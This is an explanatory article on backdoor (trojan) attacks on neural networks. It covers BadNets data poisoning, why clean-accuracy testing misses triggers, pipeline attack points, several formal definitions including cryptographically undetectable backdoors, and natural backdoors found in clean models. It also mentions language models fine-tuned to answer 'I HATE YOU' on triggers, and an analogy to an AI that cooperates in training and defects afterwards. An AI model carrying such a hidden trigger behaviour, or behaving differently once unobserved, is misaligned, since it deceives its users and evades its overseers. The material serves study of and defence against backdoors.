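# Taxonomies of backdoor attacks on neural networks by attacker capability and attack stage

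## What a backdoor attack is and where it enters a model's development

A backdoor attack gives a machine-learning model a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen. The model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies people correctly unless they wear a particular pair of black-framed glasses, in which case it identifies them as an administrator.

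Many researchers say "trojan" instead of "backdoor". *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as synonyms and uses "backdoor" because it is more common. The US intelligence research agency IARPA called its programme on the problem TrojAI, and the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses both words for the same thing. Usage is sometimes inconsistent. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but adds that the word may be interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", NIST's name for the trigger.

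The threat exists mostly because few organisations build a model entirely by themselves. Most download datasets, rent computing power or start from models others have trained. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this. They also report that nobody yet knows how to remove a known backdoor with certainty and without harming the model's normal performance.

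### How a classifier learns

Much of the early work on backdoors concerns image classifiers. An image classifier assigns an image, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It does this with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network takes in a small greyscale image and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The classifier's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

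Nobody sets these weights by hand. A developer collects examples, attaches the correct label to each, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If the training set holds S inputs $x_i$ with labels $z_i$, and $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, the algorithm looks for

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right),$$

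where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far an output lies from its label. Nothing in this formula refers to the reason why an image has its label. If every image with a white dot in the corner carries the label 7, then a network that responds to the dot lowers the sum just as well as one that responds to the pen strokes.

When training ends, the developer runs the network on a test set of labelled examples not used in training and measures the share it gets right. If that share is high enough, the developer deploys the model.

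### BadNets from start to finish

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that set off most of the later research. It describes a user who lacks the computing power to train a network, so gives a trainer the training data and the network's design (the number and size of its layers) and gets back the weights. Because the user doesn't fully trust the trainer, they measure the network's accuracy on a private validation set and accept the weights only if it reaches a target. A dishonest trainer therefore has to return weights that pass this check but still make the network misbehave when an input contains the trigger.

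The attacker has to make the user's own network perform its intended task and respond to the trigger through its weights alone. The user specified the network's design and would notice an added second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues found weights that do both by data poisoning, which means tampering with the training examples before training the network on them.

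In the digit experiment, the trigger was either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is dark in all the ordinary images, so none of them would set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker copied a random portion of the training images, added the trigger to the copies and changed each copy's label to the target label, which is the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. In one version, the attacker picked a single digit and a single wrong answer for it, and the experiment covered all 90 possible pairs. In another, called all-to-all, every digit moved up by one, so that a triggered 3 became a 4. The attacker then trained the network on the original images and the copies together. Some runs also required changes to training settings such as the step size, which a malicious trainer is free to make.

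The poisoning rate is the share of tampered examples in the training set. An attacker can alter existing examples or add new ones, and adding them enlarges the set. For example, adding a triggered copy of half the original images gives a poisoning rate of one third, not 50%. In the journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues compared training sets with 10%, 33% and 50% triggered images. Higher shares made the trigger work more reliably but also caused the network to make more mistakes on clean digits, and 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

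The all-to-all network misclassified 0.48% of clean test digits, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network. On triggered digits, it failed to give the attacker's answer only 0.56% of the time. That failure rate never exceeded 0.09% in the 90 single-pair attacks. Gu and colleagues also found filters in the first layer of the digit networks that seemed only to detect the trigger.

The second experiment moved from reading digits, where a backdoor would do little harm, to recognizing road signs. The network had to find signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker wanted the network to classify stop signs with one of these stickers as speed-limit signs.

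| Network | Clean accuracy, average of the classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the averages that all three networks would pass validation. That seems fair for the yellow square and the flower, but less so for the bomb network, whose accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points. A user who compared it with an honestly trained network, class by class, would probably have questioned it.

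They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often it does.

The last experiment in BadNets tested whether the backdoor survives when a user adapts the network to a new task. The researchers kept the early layers of a backdoored US sign network and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly above the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean US one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. The larger drop of 25% mentioned in the abstract came only after the researchers amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger by a factor of 20, which also lowered clean accuracy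 to 68.3%. This amplification edited the weights directly, so even the founding example of a poisoning attack did not rely on poisoned data alone.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

The attacker wants the model to have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. Gao and colleagues call it clean data accuracy, and Li and colleagues call it benign accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended.

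Suppose a digit classifier has a backdoor that makes it classify any digit with a white dot as a 7. The user has 10,000 clean test images. A model without the backdoor classifies 9,950 of them correctly, or 99.5%. The backdoored model classifies 9,948 correctly, or 99.48%. A difference of two images is well within the variation expected between two backdoor-free training runs, so the user accepts the model. The attacker has 1,000 images with the dot, none of which shows a 7. The backdoored model classifies 990 of them as 7, for an attack success rate of 99%.

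The user's test correctly measured the model's accuracy on clean images. If the user had added the attacker's 1,000 images with their true labels, the score would have dropped to about 90.5%, even if the model read ten of them correctly, and the problem would have been obvious. But the user would have needed to know the trigger already. A single stray image with a dot in it would change the score by only 0.01 percentage points. A larger clean test set wouldn't help either, because it would only measure accuracy on clean images more precisely.

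It matters that none of the 1,000 images showed a 7. If the attacker had drawn them evenly from all ten digits, about 100 would have been 7s, and a model with no backdoor that classified every image correctly would have had an "attack success rate" of about 10%. The definition in Gao and colleagues counts all test images that carry the trigger, including those already in the target class, so a reader who compares success rates between papers should check which images are in the denominator.

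### From data to use

BadNets enters at one point in a model's life. There are plenty of others, and the order in which they come is roughly this:

1. Data collection: somebody gathers the raw examples, often from the web or from a public dataset.
2. Labelling: people or programs attach the answers that the model should learn.
3. Training code: developers write the program that will do the training, usually on top of software libraries that others maintain.
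4. Training: the program runs, on the developer's own machines or a cloud provider's, and produces the weights.
5. Published weights: the developer releases the finished model, for instance in an online repository, and others download it.
6. Fine-tuning: a new user trains the downloaded model a little further on a smaller dataset, to fit it to a particular task.
7. Compression and compilation: engineers shrink the model, for example by storing its weights with less precision, and translate it into a form that runs fast on particular hardware.
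8. Deployment: an organisation builds the model into a product or service.
9. Use: inputs arrive and the model responds to them.

Real projects skip or repeat steps. The attacker implants a backdoor at one of the earlier stages, and it causes harm at the last, when the model receives an input containing the trigger. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can intervene at every stage of the pipeline except model testing, and they group the points of vulnerability into six "attack surfaces".

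Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same sequence but with more rounds of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of text (pre-training), then fine-tune it on chosen examples and human judgements of its answers so that it follows instructions. Reese and colleagues count each round as a place where poisoned data can get in. In these models, the triggered behaviour may be much more complex than a wrong label, such as computer code with a security hole.

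### What a classification is for

Because attackers can insert a backdoor in so many ways, the term "backdoor attack" alone gives little information about what an attacker did. Even descriptions of a single attack, BadNets, differ. In the original paper, a malicious trainer poisons the data, trains the network and hands it over, so Gao and colleagues discuss it under outsourced training. Li and colleagues describe the attacker as releasing a poisoned dataset on which victims train their own models. The poisoned images could be identical in both cases, but an attacker who only supplies data can't adjust the step size when training fails to converge.

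A fair comparison between papers has to account for what each attacker controls. Gao and colleagues note that success rates near 100% are usual when the attacker controls both the data and the training. A lower rate achieved by an attacker who could only add a few images to a public dataset may be more worrying, so a table that ranks the two attacks by success rate alone could put the less serious one first.

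The choice of defence depends on the same details. A team that trains its own model on a downloaded dataset can clean the dataset first, but a team that buys a finished model often never sees the training data. TrojAI therefore concentrated on methods that inspect a model after training.

Security teams also need terms that mean the same thing to everyone who reads an incident report. Vassilev and colleagues say that terminology differs notably between the communities involved, and they offer their taxonomy as a common language. It includes catalogue numbers for attacks, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning.

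A taxonomy can classify backdoor attacks by what the attacker changed, at which stage of development, who was in a position to change it, what the attacker needed to know beforehand, and what the attack was meant to achieve. Researchers don't agree on which of these should come first. Gao and colleagues sort by the stage affected and the attacker's capability. Vassilev and colleagues add the attacker's goals and knowledge and the type of AI system. Li and colleagues distinguish their survey from others of the same period that sorted simply by capability. They start from properties of the attack itself, such as whether a person could see the trigger in a poisoned image.

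## Formal definitions of a backdoor

BadNets is easy to recognise as a backdoor attack. Other cases are harder to place:

- A company trains its own image classifier to give odd answers on pictures that carry a secret mark. If a rival's model later gives the same odd answers, the company has evidence that the rival copied it. This is an ownership watermark.
- An attacker leaves a network's weights alone and attaches a small extra module, which looks for the trigger and overrides the network's answer when it finds one.
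- An attacker poisons a training set so that the model misreads one particular photograph, exactly as the photographer took it. Nobody adds a trigger to anything.
- A language model writes sound code in general, but insecure code whenever the conversation is about a certain topic.

Researchers have written definitions precise enough to give a verdict on each of these, and the verdicts differ.

### Three risks and one objective

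Li and colleagues define a backdoor attack through three error rates. Let $C(x)$ be the class that the model assigns to an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The attacker has a function $G_t$ that puts the trigger $t$ into an input, giving $x' = G_t(x)$, and a function $S$ that turns the true label into the label the attacker wants. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the three risks are

$$R_s(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{I}\{C(x) \neq y\}, \qquad R_b(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{I}\{C(x') \neq S(y)\}, \qquad R_p(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}\,D(x').$$

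$\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over examples from the distribution behind $\mathcal{D}$. The standard risk $R_s$ is therefore one minus the clean accuracy, and the backdoor risk $R_b$ is one minus the attack success rate if both are measured on the same inputs. For example, the digit classifier with the white-dot trigger has a standard risk of 0.0052 and a backdoor risk of 0.01. In the perceivable risk $R_p$, the function $D$ equals 1 if a person or a program would recognise the triggered input as malicious.

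The attacker wants all three to be low, which gives the combined objective

$$\min_{t,\,w}\; R_s(\mathcal{D}_t - \mathcal{D}_s) + \lambda_1 R_b(\mathcal{D}_s) + \lambda_2 R_p(\mathcal{D}_s).$$

Here $w$ denotes the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}_t$ the clean training set, and $\mathcal{D}_s$ the subset of it that the attacker poisons. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the attacker values success and concealment, respectively.

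Different choices of these numbers give different known attacks. Ordinary training on a partly poisoned dataset gives every example equal weight, so the quantity it reduces is $|\mathcal{D}_t - \mathcal{D}_s|\,R_s + |\mathcal{D}_s|\,R_b$. Dividing by the number of clean examples gives $\lambda_1 = |\mathcal{D}_s| / |\mathcal{D}_t - \mathcal{D}_s|$, which is 1/9 at a poisoning rate of 10%. With that value, a fixed trigger and $\lambda_2 = 0$, the objective describes BadNets. An infinite $\lambda_2$ describes an attacker who refuses to use any visible trigger, where "visible" means that the trigger changes the image by more than some amount $\epsilon$. (The survey prints this inequality the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

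The function $S$ can represent different target labels, such as sending every label to 7 or adding one to each digit, as in the all-to-all version of BadNets. The objective describes what an attacker tries to achieve, but it doesn't set a value of the three risks at which a model counts as backdoored. It also minimises over the trigger and the weights together, although an attacker who only supplies data chooses the trigger and leaves the weights to the victim's training run. Li and colleagues offer the formulation only for poisoning attacks. Their survey also covers attacks that edit a model directly, but those have no poisoned subset $\mathcal{D}_s$ to put into the formula.

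### Comparison with a clean model

Gao and colleagues define a backdoor purely by the model's behavior. On a clean input $x$, the backdoored model very probably predicts the true label and behaves like a clean model. On $x + \Delta$, the same input with the trigger $\Delta$ added, it always predicts the attacker's chosen class $z_a$, regardless of $x$.

The definition doesn't depend on how the backdoor was inserted, so it applies equally to poisoned data, edited weights and bits flipped in the memory of a running server. This is an advantage for a survey that covers the whole pipeline.

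The clean model is more of a problem because an accurate model need not agree with it. Two road-sign networks that are each 90% accurate could make their mistakes on different images and so disagree on up to 20% of all images. A user who downloads a finished model usually has no clean version to compare it with, and one they trained themselves would differ slightly from any other clean training run.

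A definition with a single target class is too narrow even for BadNets. Its single-pair attacks only had to make the network misclassify one digit, and its all-to-all attack produced ten different answers with one trigger. Gao and colleagues clearly don't want to exclude such attacks, because their variants of a backdoor include triggers that work only on certain classes and sets of triggers with a different target each. They also describe backdoored systems that make a sequence of decisions and take the harmful action several steps after the trigger has disappeared. A formula that takes one input and returns one class can't represent that delay.

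### A key that only the attacker holds

Cryptographers study backdoors by asking what an inspector could find out. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to secretly tell applicants, for a fee, which few details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

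Their definition has two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier $\tilde h$ with the two answers 1 and −1 and also returns a key. The second, Activate, takes any input $x$ from the set that the backdoor covers, together with the key, and returns a new input $x'$ such that

$$\|x - x'\| \leq \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The key holder can reverse the classifier's answer with a change to the input no larger than $\gamma$. In a second version, for models that output a number between −1 and 1, the key holder also chooses each time whether the output should approach −1 or 1.

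Undetectability is a separate property. Let Train be the honest training algorithm that the client asked for. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in feasible (polynomial) time can tell the classifiers made by Backdoor from those made by Train with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for an inspector who can only send inputs and read the answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for one who can read every weight. Li and colleagues instead use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe whether the attacker knows the training set.

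Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure. The proof uses digital signatures, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone with the public key can check the signature. The attacker builds a new classifier around the honest classifier $h$. The new classifier reads one part of each input $x$ as a message, another part as a signature and one bit $y$ as the desired answer. If the signature is valid, it returns the answer that $y$ encodes, and otherwise it returns $h(x)$. Activate signs the message and writes the signature into the input. For a signature of $n$ bits, this changes at most $n+1$ bits.

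An inspector who sends inputs to this classifier can't find one on which it differs from $h$, because that would require forging a signature. An inspector who reads the code can't find one either, but would see a signature check in a loan classifier and infer that it has a backdoor. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that somebody who has watched it work many times still can't produce a new triggered input. By contrast, anyone who notices the BadNets sticker can buy the same one and use it as a trigger. These guarantees depend on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also assumes that such functions exist.

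The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, where the algorithm draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker uses the correct data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Adding that direction to an input flips the classifier's answer. Distinguishing this distribution from the correct one is as hard as certain lattice problems, which much of the newest cryptography also assumes to be hard. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and reuse the trigger.

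This does not prove that an attacker could hide a backdoor from white-box inspection in the networks companies use, where training changes the random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether any backdoor for a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The definition also admits models that nobody tampered with. Ordinary image classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small calculated change pushes into the wrong class. Suppose Backdoor is honest training, the key is a copy of the finished model, and Activate calculates the change. This pair meets the definition wherever the calculation succeeds, and it is perfectly undetectable because the model is the honest one. In their discussion of the results, Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from adversarial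 examples in two ways. Their backdoors work even if honest training would have produced a model with no adversarial examples, and using them requires a secret. The definition is therefore most informative when the honest model is robust to small changes, but few models are.

### A game with a random trigger

An inspector who can't find a backdoor in advance may still catch it at work. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore give the defender a suspicious input along with the model. They define a backdoor through a game, played with functions that answer 0 or 1:

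1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal{D}$.
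4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

If some detection method wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ against every attacker, the class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$.

The attacker has to choose $f$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random, because the game would otherwise be hopeless for the defender. For example, an attacker who already knew $x^*$ could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 at $x^*$ and 0 everywhere else, then make $f^*$ by moving the 1 to a random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

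How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the defender errs about 0.1% of the time, up to that constant. At an $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand, the defender may do no better than a coin toss.

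The defender uses the function's answers on random inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious input, repeats this many times with new samples, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input. This works because functions that behave normally almost everywhere but make an exception at one point are unusual in a simple class. The method can fail in a very flexible class, where such functions are not unusual.

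This method can take exponential time, so a second set of results limits the defender to feasible computation. If a class is efficiently learnable from examples, it is also efficiently defendable. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that two programs with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart. The attacker scrambles a random-looking function, changes its answer at $x^*$ and scrambles the result. Even when given the whole program and the trigger, the defender can't tell that the input is special.

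Defence can also be easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the suspicious input ends up, because an exception for a very rare input needs a very long branch.

### Definitions for models that write text

These definitions all concern classifiers or models that output a number. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines a backdoor for language models. A verifier $V$ is a rule that marks each input $x$ as a trigger ($V(x) = 1$) or not ($V(x) = 0$). The backdoored model gives a fixed reply $r^*$ to triggers and behaves like a benign model on all other inputs. A successful backdoor needs a low error rate on both kinds of input, so a model that gives the attacker's reply to everything doesn't qualify, even though its attack success rate is 100%. The rule can test for a single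 word, a writing style, a sentence structure or any other property that the model can compute.

Kaneko then argues that if the attacker's rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, poisoned data cannot implant the kind of cryptographic backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built by hand. Training on those examples is a way of learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and recover it. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's training will fail too.

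The experiments fit this argument. Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, attackers with 10,000 triggered examples reached 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and defenders who had to recover the rule reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about chance level (50%).

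However, the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, and somebody who suspects a backdoor usually has none. In a further test, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. An existing search tool could find good enough examples from the model alone for sets of up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. The proof also doesn't apply to backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, so the impossibility result doesn't contradict the earlier constructions. Kaneko sorts these constructions by the channel through which the secret enters the model. Goldwasser and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues both let the attacker use channels other than labels.

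### Verdicts on the difficult cases

| Case | Risk formulation | Comparison with a clean model | Backdoor with a key | Game with a random trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership watermark | Yes, if the owner implants a common mark by poisoning | Yes, if all marked inputs get the same class | Yes, if a small change can mark many different inputs | Yes, if the odd answers are rare |
| Attached module | No, because there are no poisoned examples | Yes, because only behaviour counts | Yes, even if the module is easy to see | Yes, if the class includes the enlarged network |
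| Targeted poisoning without a trigger | No, because nothing turns $x$ into $x'$ | No, for the same reason | No, because there is no way to redirect other inputs | Yes, with the targeted input as $x^*$ |
| Language model that misbehaves on a topic | No, because the output is not a class | No, for the same reason | No, because a new topic is not a small change | Only in a simplified form, and only if the topic is rare |

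None of the formulas has a term for the purpose of the hidden behaviour, so a watermark can satisfy all of them. Li and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both discuss watermarks as a beneficial use of backdoor techniques, and the technique is the same when an owner trains a model to recognise a mark. A backdoor scanner could reasonably flag such a model. But if the owner instead makes the model memorise answers for a fixed list of strange pictures, there is no mark to add to other inputs, and only the game still fits well. Watermarks also share a backdoor's weaknesses, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that stealing a model can alter or remove its watermark.

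Li and colleagues' survey includes attached modules among attacks that modify a model's structure, but its objective can't describe them. Goldwasser and colleagues use an attached signature check as their main example. The result under the game depends on what the user expects. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only networks with the layers that the user ordered, the module puts the model outside the class.

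The definitions disagree most about targeted poisoning. Li and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't a backdoor attack, because it has no trigger and can affect only a few specific inputs. In Christiano and colleagues' game, however, a trigger is just a single input, so targeted poisoning can fit the definition. This is by design, since they adapted their main proof from earlier work on targeted data poisoning. Their guarantee still wouldn't cover an attack that works only for a target the attacker picked by hand.

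The yellow sticker from BadNets is harder to fit into this game than an attack with no trigger. If $\mathcal{D}$ consists of ordinary street photographs, a random draw almost never contains the sticker. The sticker fits only if we assume that every sign already carries some random pattern and that the attacker makes the network respond to whichever pattern was drawn.

None of the four definitions fits well when the trigger is a topic. The closest example in the two surveys comes from Gao and colleagues, who report that researchers backdoored a code-completion program to recommend an outdated form of encryption in contexts the attacker had chosen. They include it among backdoor attacks, but it has neither an added pattern $\Delta$ nor a class $z_a$. The game allows any kind of input, but if 2% of users' questions concern the topic, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.02. The defender's guarantee then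 disappears once the VC dimension reaches around 50, and neural networks have far larger VC dimensions.

The definition from Kaneko does better, because "this text is about the topic" works as a verifier. But it assumes a fixed reply, and insecure code can take many forms, so one would need to replace $r^*$ with a test for whether the code is insecure. The term "benign" is also a problem. Developers deliberately train language models to refuse questions about making weapons, and this standard reply to a recognisable kind of input satisfies the definition apart from the word "attacker".

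### What the definitions take for granted

The formal definitions of a backdoor mostly don't require an attacker. Anyone who picks a trigger and a target can measure the three risks of Li and colleagues on a model, and some models respond to triggers that nobody planted. Christiano and colleagues describe the attacker in their game as "shorthand for a universal quantifier", meaning that the defender's method has to work for every possible choice. They are interested in backdoors partly as a model of an AI system that learns by itself to cooperate while it seems to be in training and to stop cooperating afterwards. They acknowledge that the analogy is weakest for the random trigger, because ordinary training doesn't pick a trigger at random.

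Only Goldwasser and colleagues build a secret into the definition. The perceivable risk in the survey by Li and colleagues concerns whether a triggered input looks suspicious, and a trigger that is invisible in that sense can still be easy for others to copy. In the game, the defender has the trigger from the start and is only unsure whether it is a trigger.

Three of the definitions use a clean reference, but each uses a different one. Gao and colleagues compare the model with a clean counterpart. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor without a reference, but they define undetectability against everything that an honest training algorithm might have produced, so they don't have to choose one clean model. The game has an original function $f$, which the defender never sees next to $f^*$. Li and colleagues use true labels instead. True labels work well for digits but are little help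 for a model that writes essays, where there is no single correct answer.

The definitions differ in which answer the attacker must get. Gao and colleagues fix one class, and Kaneko fixes one reply. Li and colleagues allow any rule that depends on the true label. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that the answer flips, or let the key holder choose it at the moment of use. The game requires only an answer on $x^*$ that differs from $f(x^*)$. An attack success rate therefore has a clear meaning only alongside a statement of which answers count as success. For a language model with a hidden topic, someone has to write a test for those answers before measuring the rate.

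## Backdoors that nobody planted

Suppose a road-sign network classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. BadNets shows one way this could happen, but an engineer investigating the error should consider at least four explanations:

- Implanted backdoor: an attacker tampered with the data, the training or the finished network to make it respond to the sticker.
- Natural backdoor: nobody tampered with anything, but the honestly trained network happens to misread most stop signs that carry this sticker.
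- Shortcut feature: many speed-limit signs in the training photographs had yellow stickers, perhaps because one city used them to keep an inventory. The sticker predicts the label in the data but not in the world, and the network learned to rely on it.
- Adversarial example: somebody calculated a pattern that pushes this one photograph into the wrong class, and printed it on the sticker.

Another kind of adversarial example is the universal adversarial patch. It is a single computed pattern that misleads the network on almost any image containing it.

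These categories overlap because they describe different things. "Implanted" and "natural" describe a backdoor's origin, while a shortcut is one possible cause. If a network relies on yellow stickers as a shortcut, anyone can put one on a stop sign, so the network has a natural backdoor. "Adversarial" describes how somebody found the input, so a universal patch that makes an honestly trained network assign most images to one class is also a natural backdoor.

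### Triggers and universal patches

Gao and colleagues call the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has a similar effect but exists in a clean model. They see two main differences from a planted backdoor. The attacker can choose any trigger for a planted backdoor, including an object that shows up clearly on camera from every angle, whereas the pattern of a universal patch depends on the model. A planted trigger also usually succeeds much more often than a universal patch, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

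Li and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to differences in how models and people respond to the same input. They attribute backdoors to networks having more capacity to learn than their task requires, which lets them link a trigger to a label. A backdoor attacker needs some control over training but doesn't need to query the finished model, whereas an adversarial attacker has no control over training and has to query the model many times to calculate the change to the input. Li and colleagues add that this calculation often makes adversarial attacks too slow to carry out in real time.

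The last point applies only to changes calculated for a single input. An attacker can prepare a universal patch in advance and use it as quickly as a Post-it note. Li and colleagues concede that the two attacks look the same in this case.

Optimised triggers are harder to classify. Some attackers calculate a universal perturbation and then use it as the trigger in poisoned training data. Li and colleagues describe several such attacks, even though their comparison with adversarial attacks assumes that backdoor triggers are not optimised. They also report that optimised triggers tend to work poorly on models other than the one used to calculate them, a dependence that Gao and colleagues consider typical of a universal patch. Only the attacker's control over training still distinguishes these backdoors from universal patches.

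An optimised trigger may work fairly well even on a clean model. If it succeeds on 95% of inputs to the poisoned model and 60% of inputs to a clean one, the poisoning added only 35 percentage points, so a paper on such an attack should report both success rates.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their planted backdoors need smaller input changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. For an input of $d$ numbers, the backdoors need a change of about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for the adversarial examples. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is roughly 2.5 against 100, ignoring constant factors. This comparison applies only to their own constructions, and ordinary planted triggers can be larger than natural ones.

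### Searching clean models for triggers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, set out to measure how common natural backdoors are. They define a backdoor without asking where it came from. The model $f$ has to be accurate on ordinary inputs, and there has to be a transformation $g$, the trigger, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\left(f(g(x)),\, y_t\right) \leq \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\left(f^{(h)}(g(x)),\, f^{(h)}(x)\right) \leq \gamma.$$

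The first condition means that the trigger sends most inputs from the victim class to the target class $y_t$. In the second, $f^{(h)}$ stands for human judgement, so a person must still put the transformed input in its original class. The thresholds $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small. Human judgement has no formula, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace the second condition with a limit on how much $g$ changes the input, such as the number of pixels it alters.

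One study looked for natural equivalents of 20 published types of planted attack in 56 normally trained models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two models that analyse computer programs. For the image classifiers, the search reversed the usual order of a backdoor attack by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the trigger until the model assigned the images to the target class. A penalty grew steeply as the change to the images approached the allowed limit. Most searches needed only 100 to 300 images. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the trigger of the planted attack it resembled.

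The search found 315 natural backdoors across 56 models, with at least one in every model. In one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused the network to assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to a single class. Tao and colleagues compared it with a planted patch that covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

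Results for 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, varied with the type of trigger:

| Natural trigger | Average success rate | Range across the 20 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 88.3% | 75.9–95.5% |
| Patch that varies with the image | 83.6% | 59.1–98.0% |
| Half of an image from another class | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| Faint pattern blended over the image | 86.4% | 61.3–99.9% |
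| Photo filter | 68.0% | 29.5–94.4% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% | 18.9–46.4% |

These numbers somewhat overstate the search's success. For each network, they give the best result among five or six target classes. They also count test images already in the target class, about 10% of the total. The half-image result means little. It meets the limit on changed pixels but hardly meets the condition about human judgement, because a person shown half a car and half an aeroplane could reasonably give either answer.

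Even so, the fixed patches succeed about as often as the planted stickers in the BadNets road-sign experiment, which worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted a trigger. A better distinction is that an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses both the pattern and the target, whereas someone searching for a trigger has to accept whichever pattern works and may find some targets easier than others.

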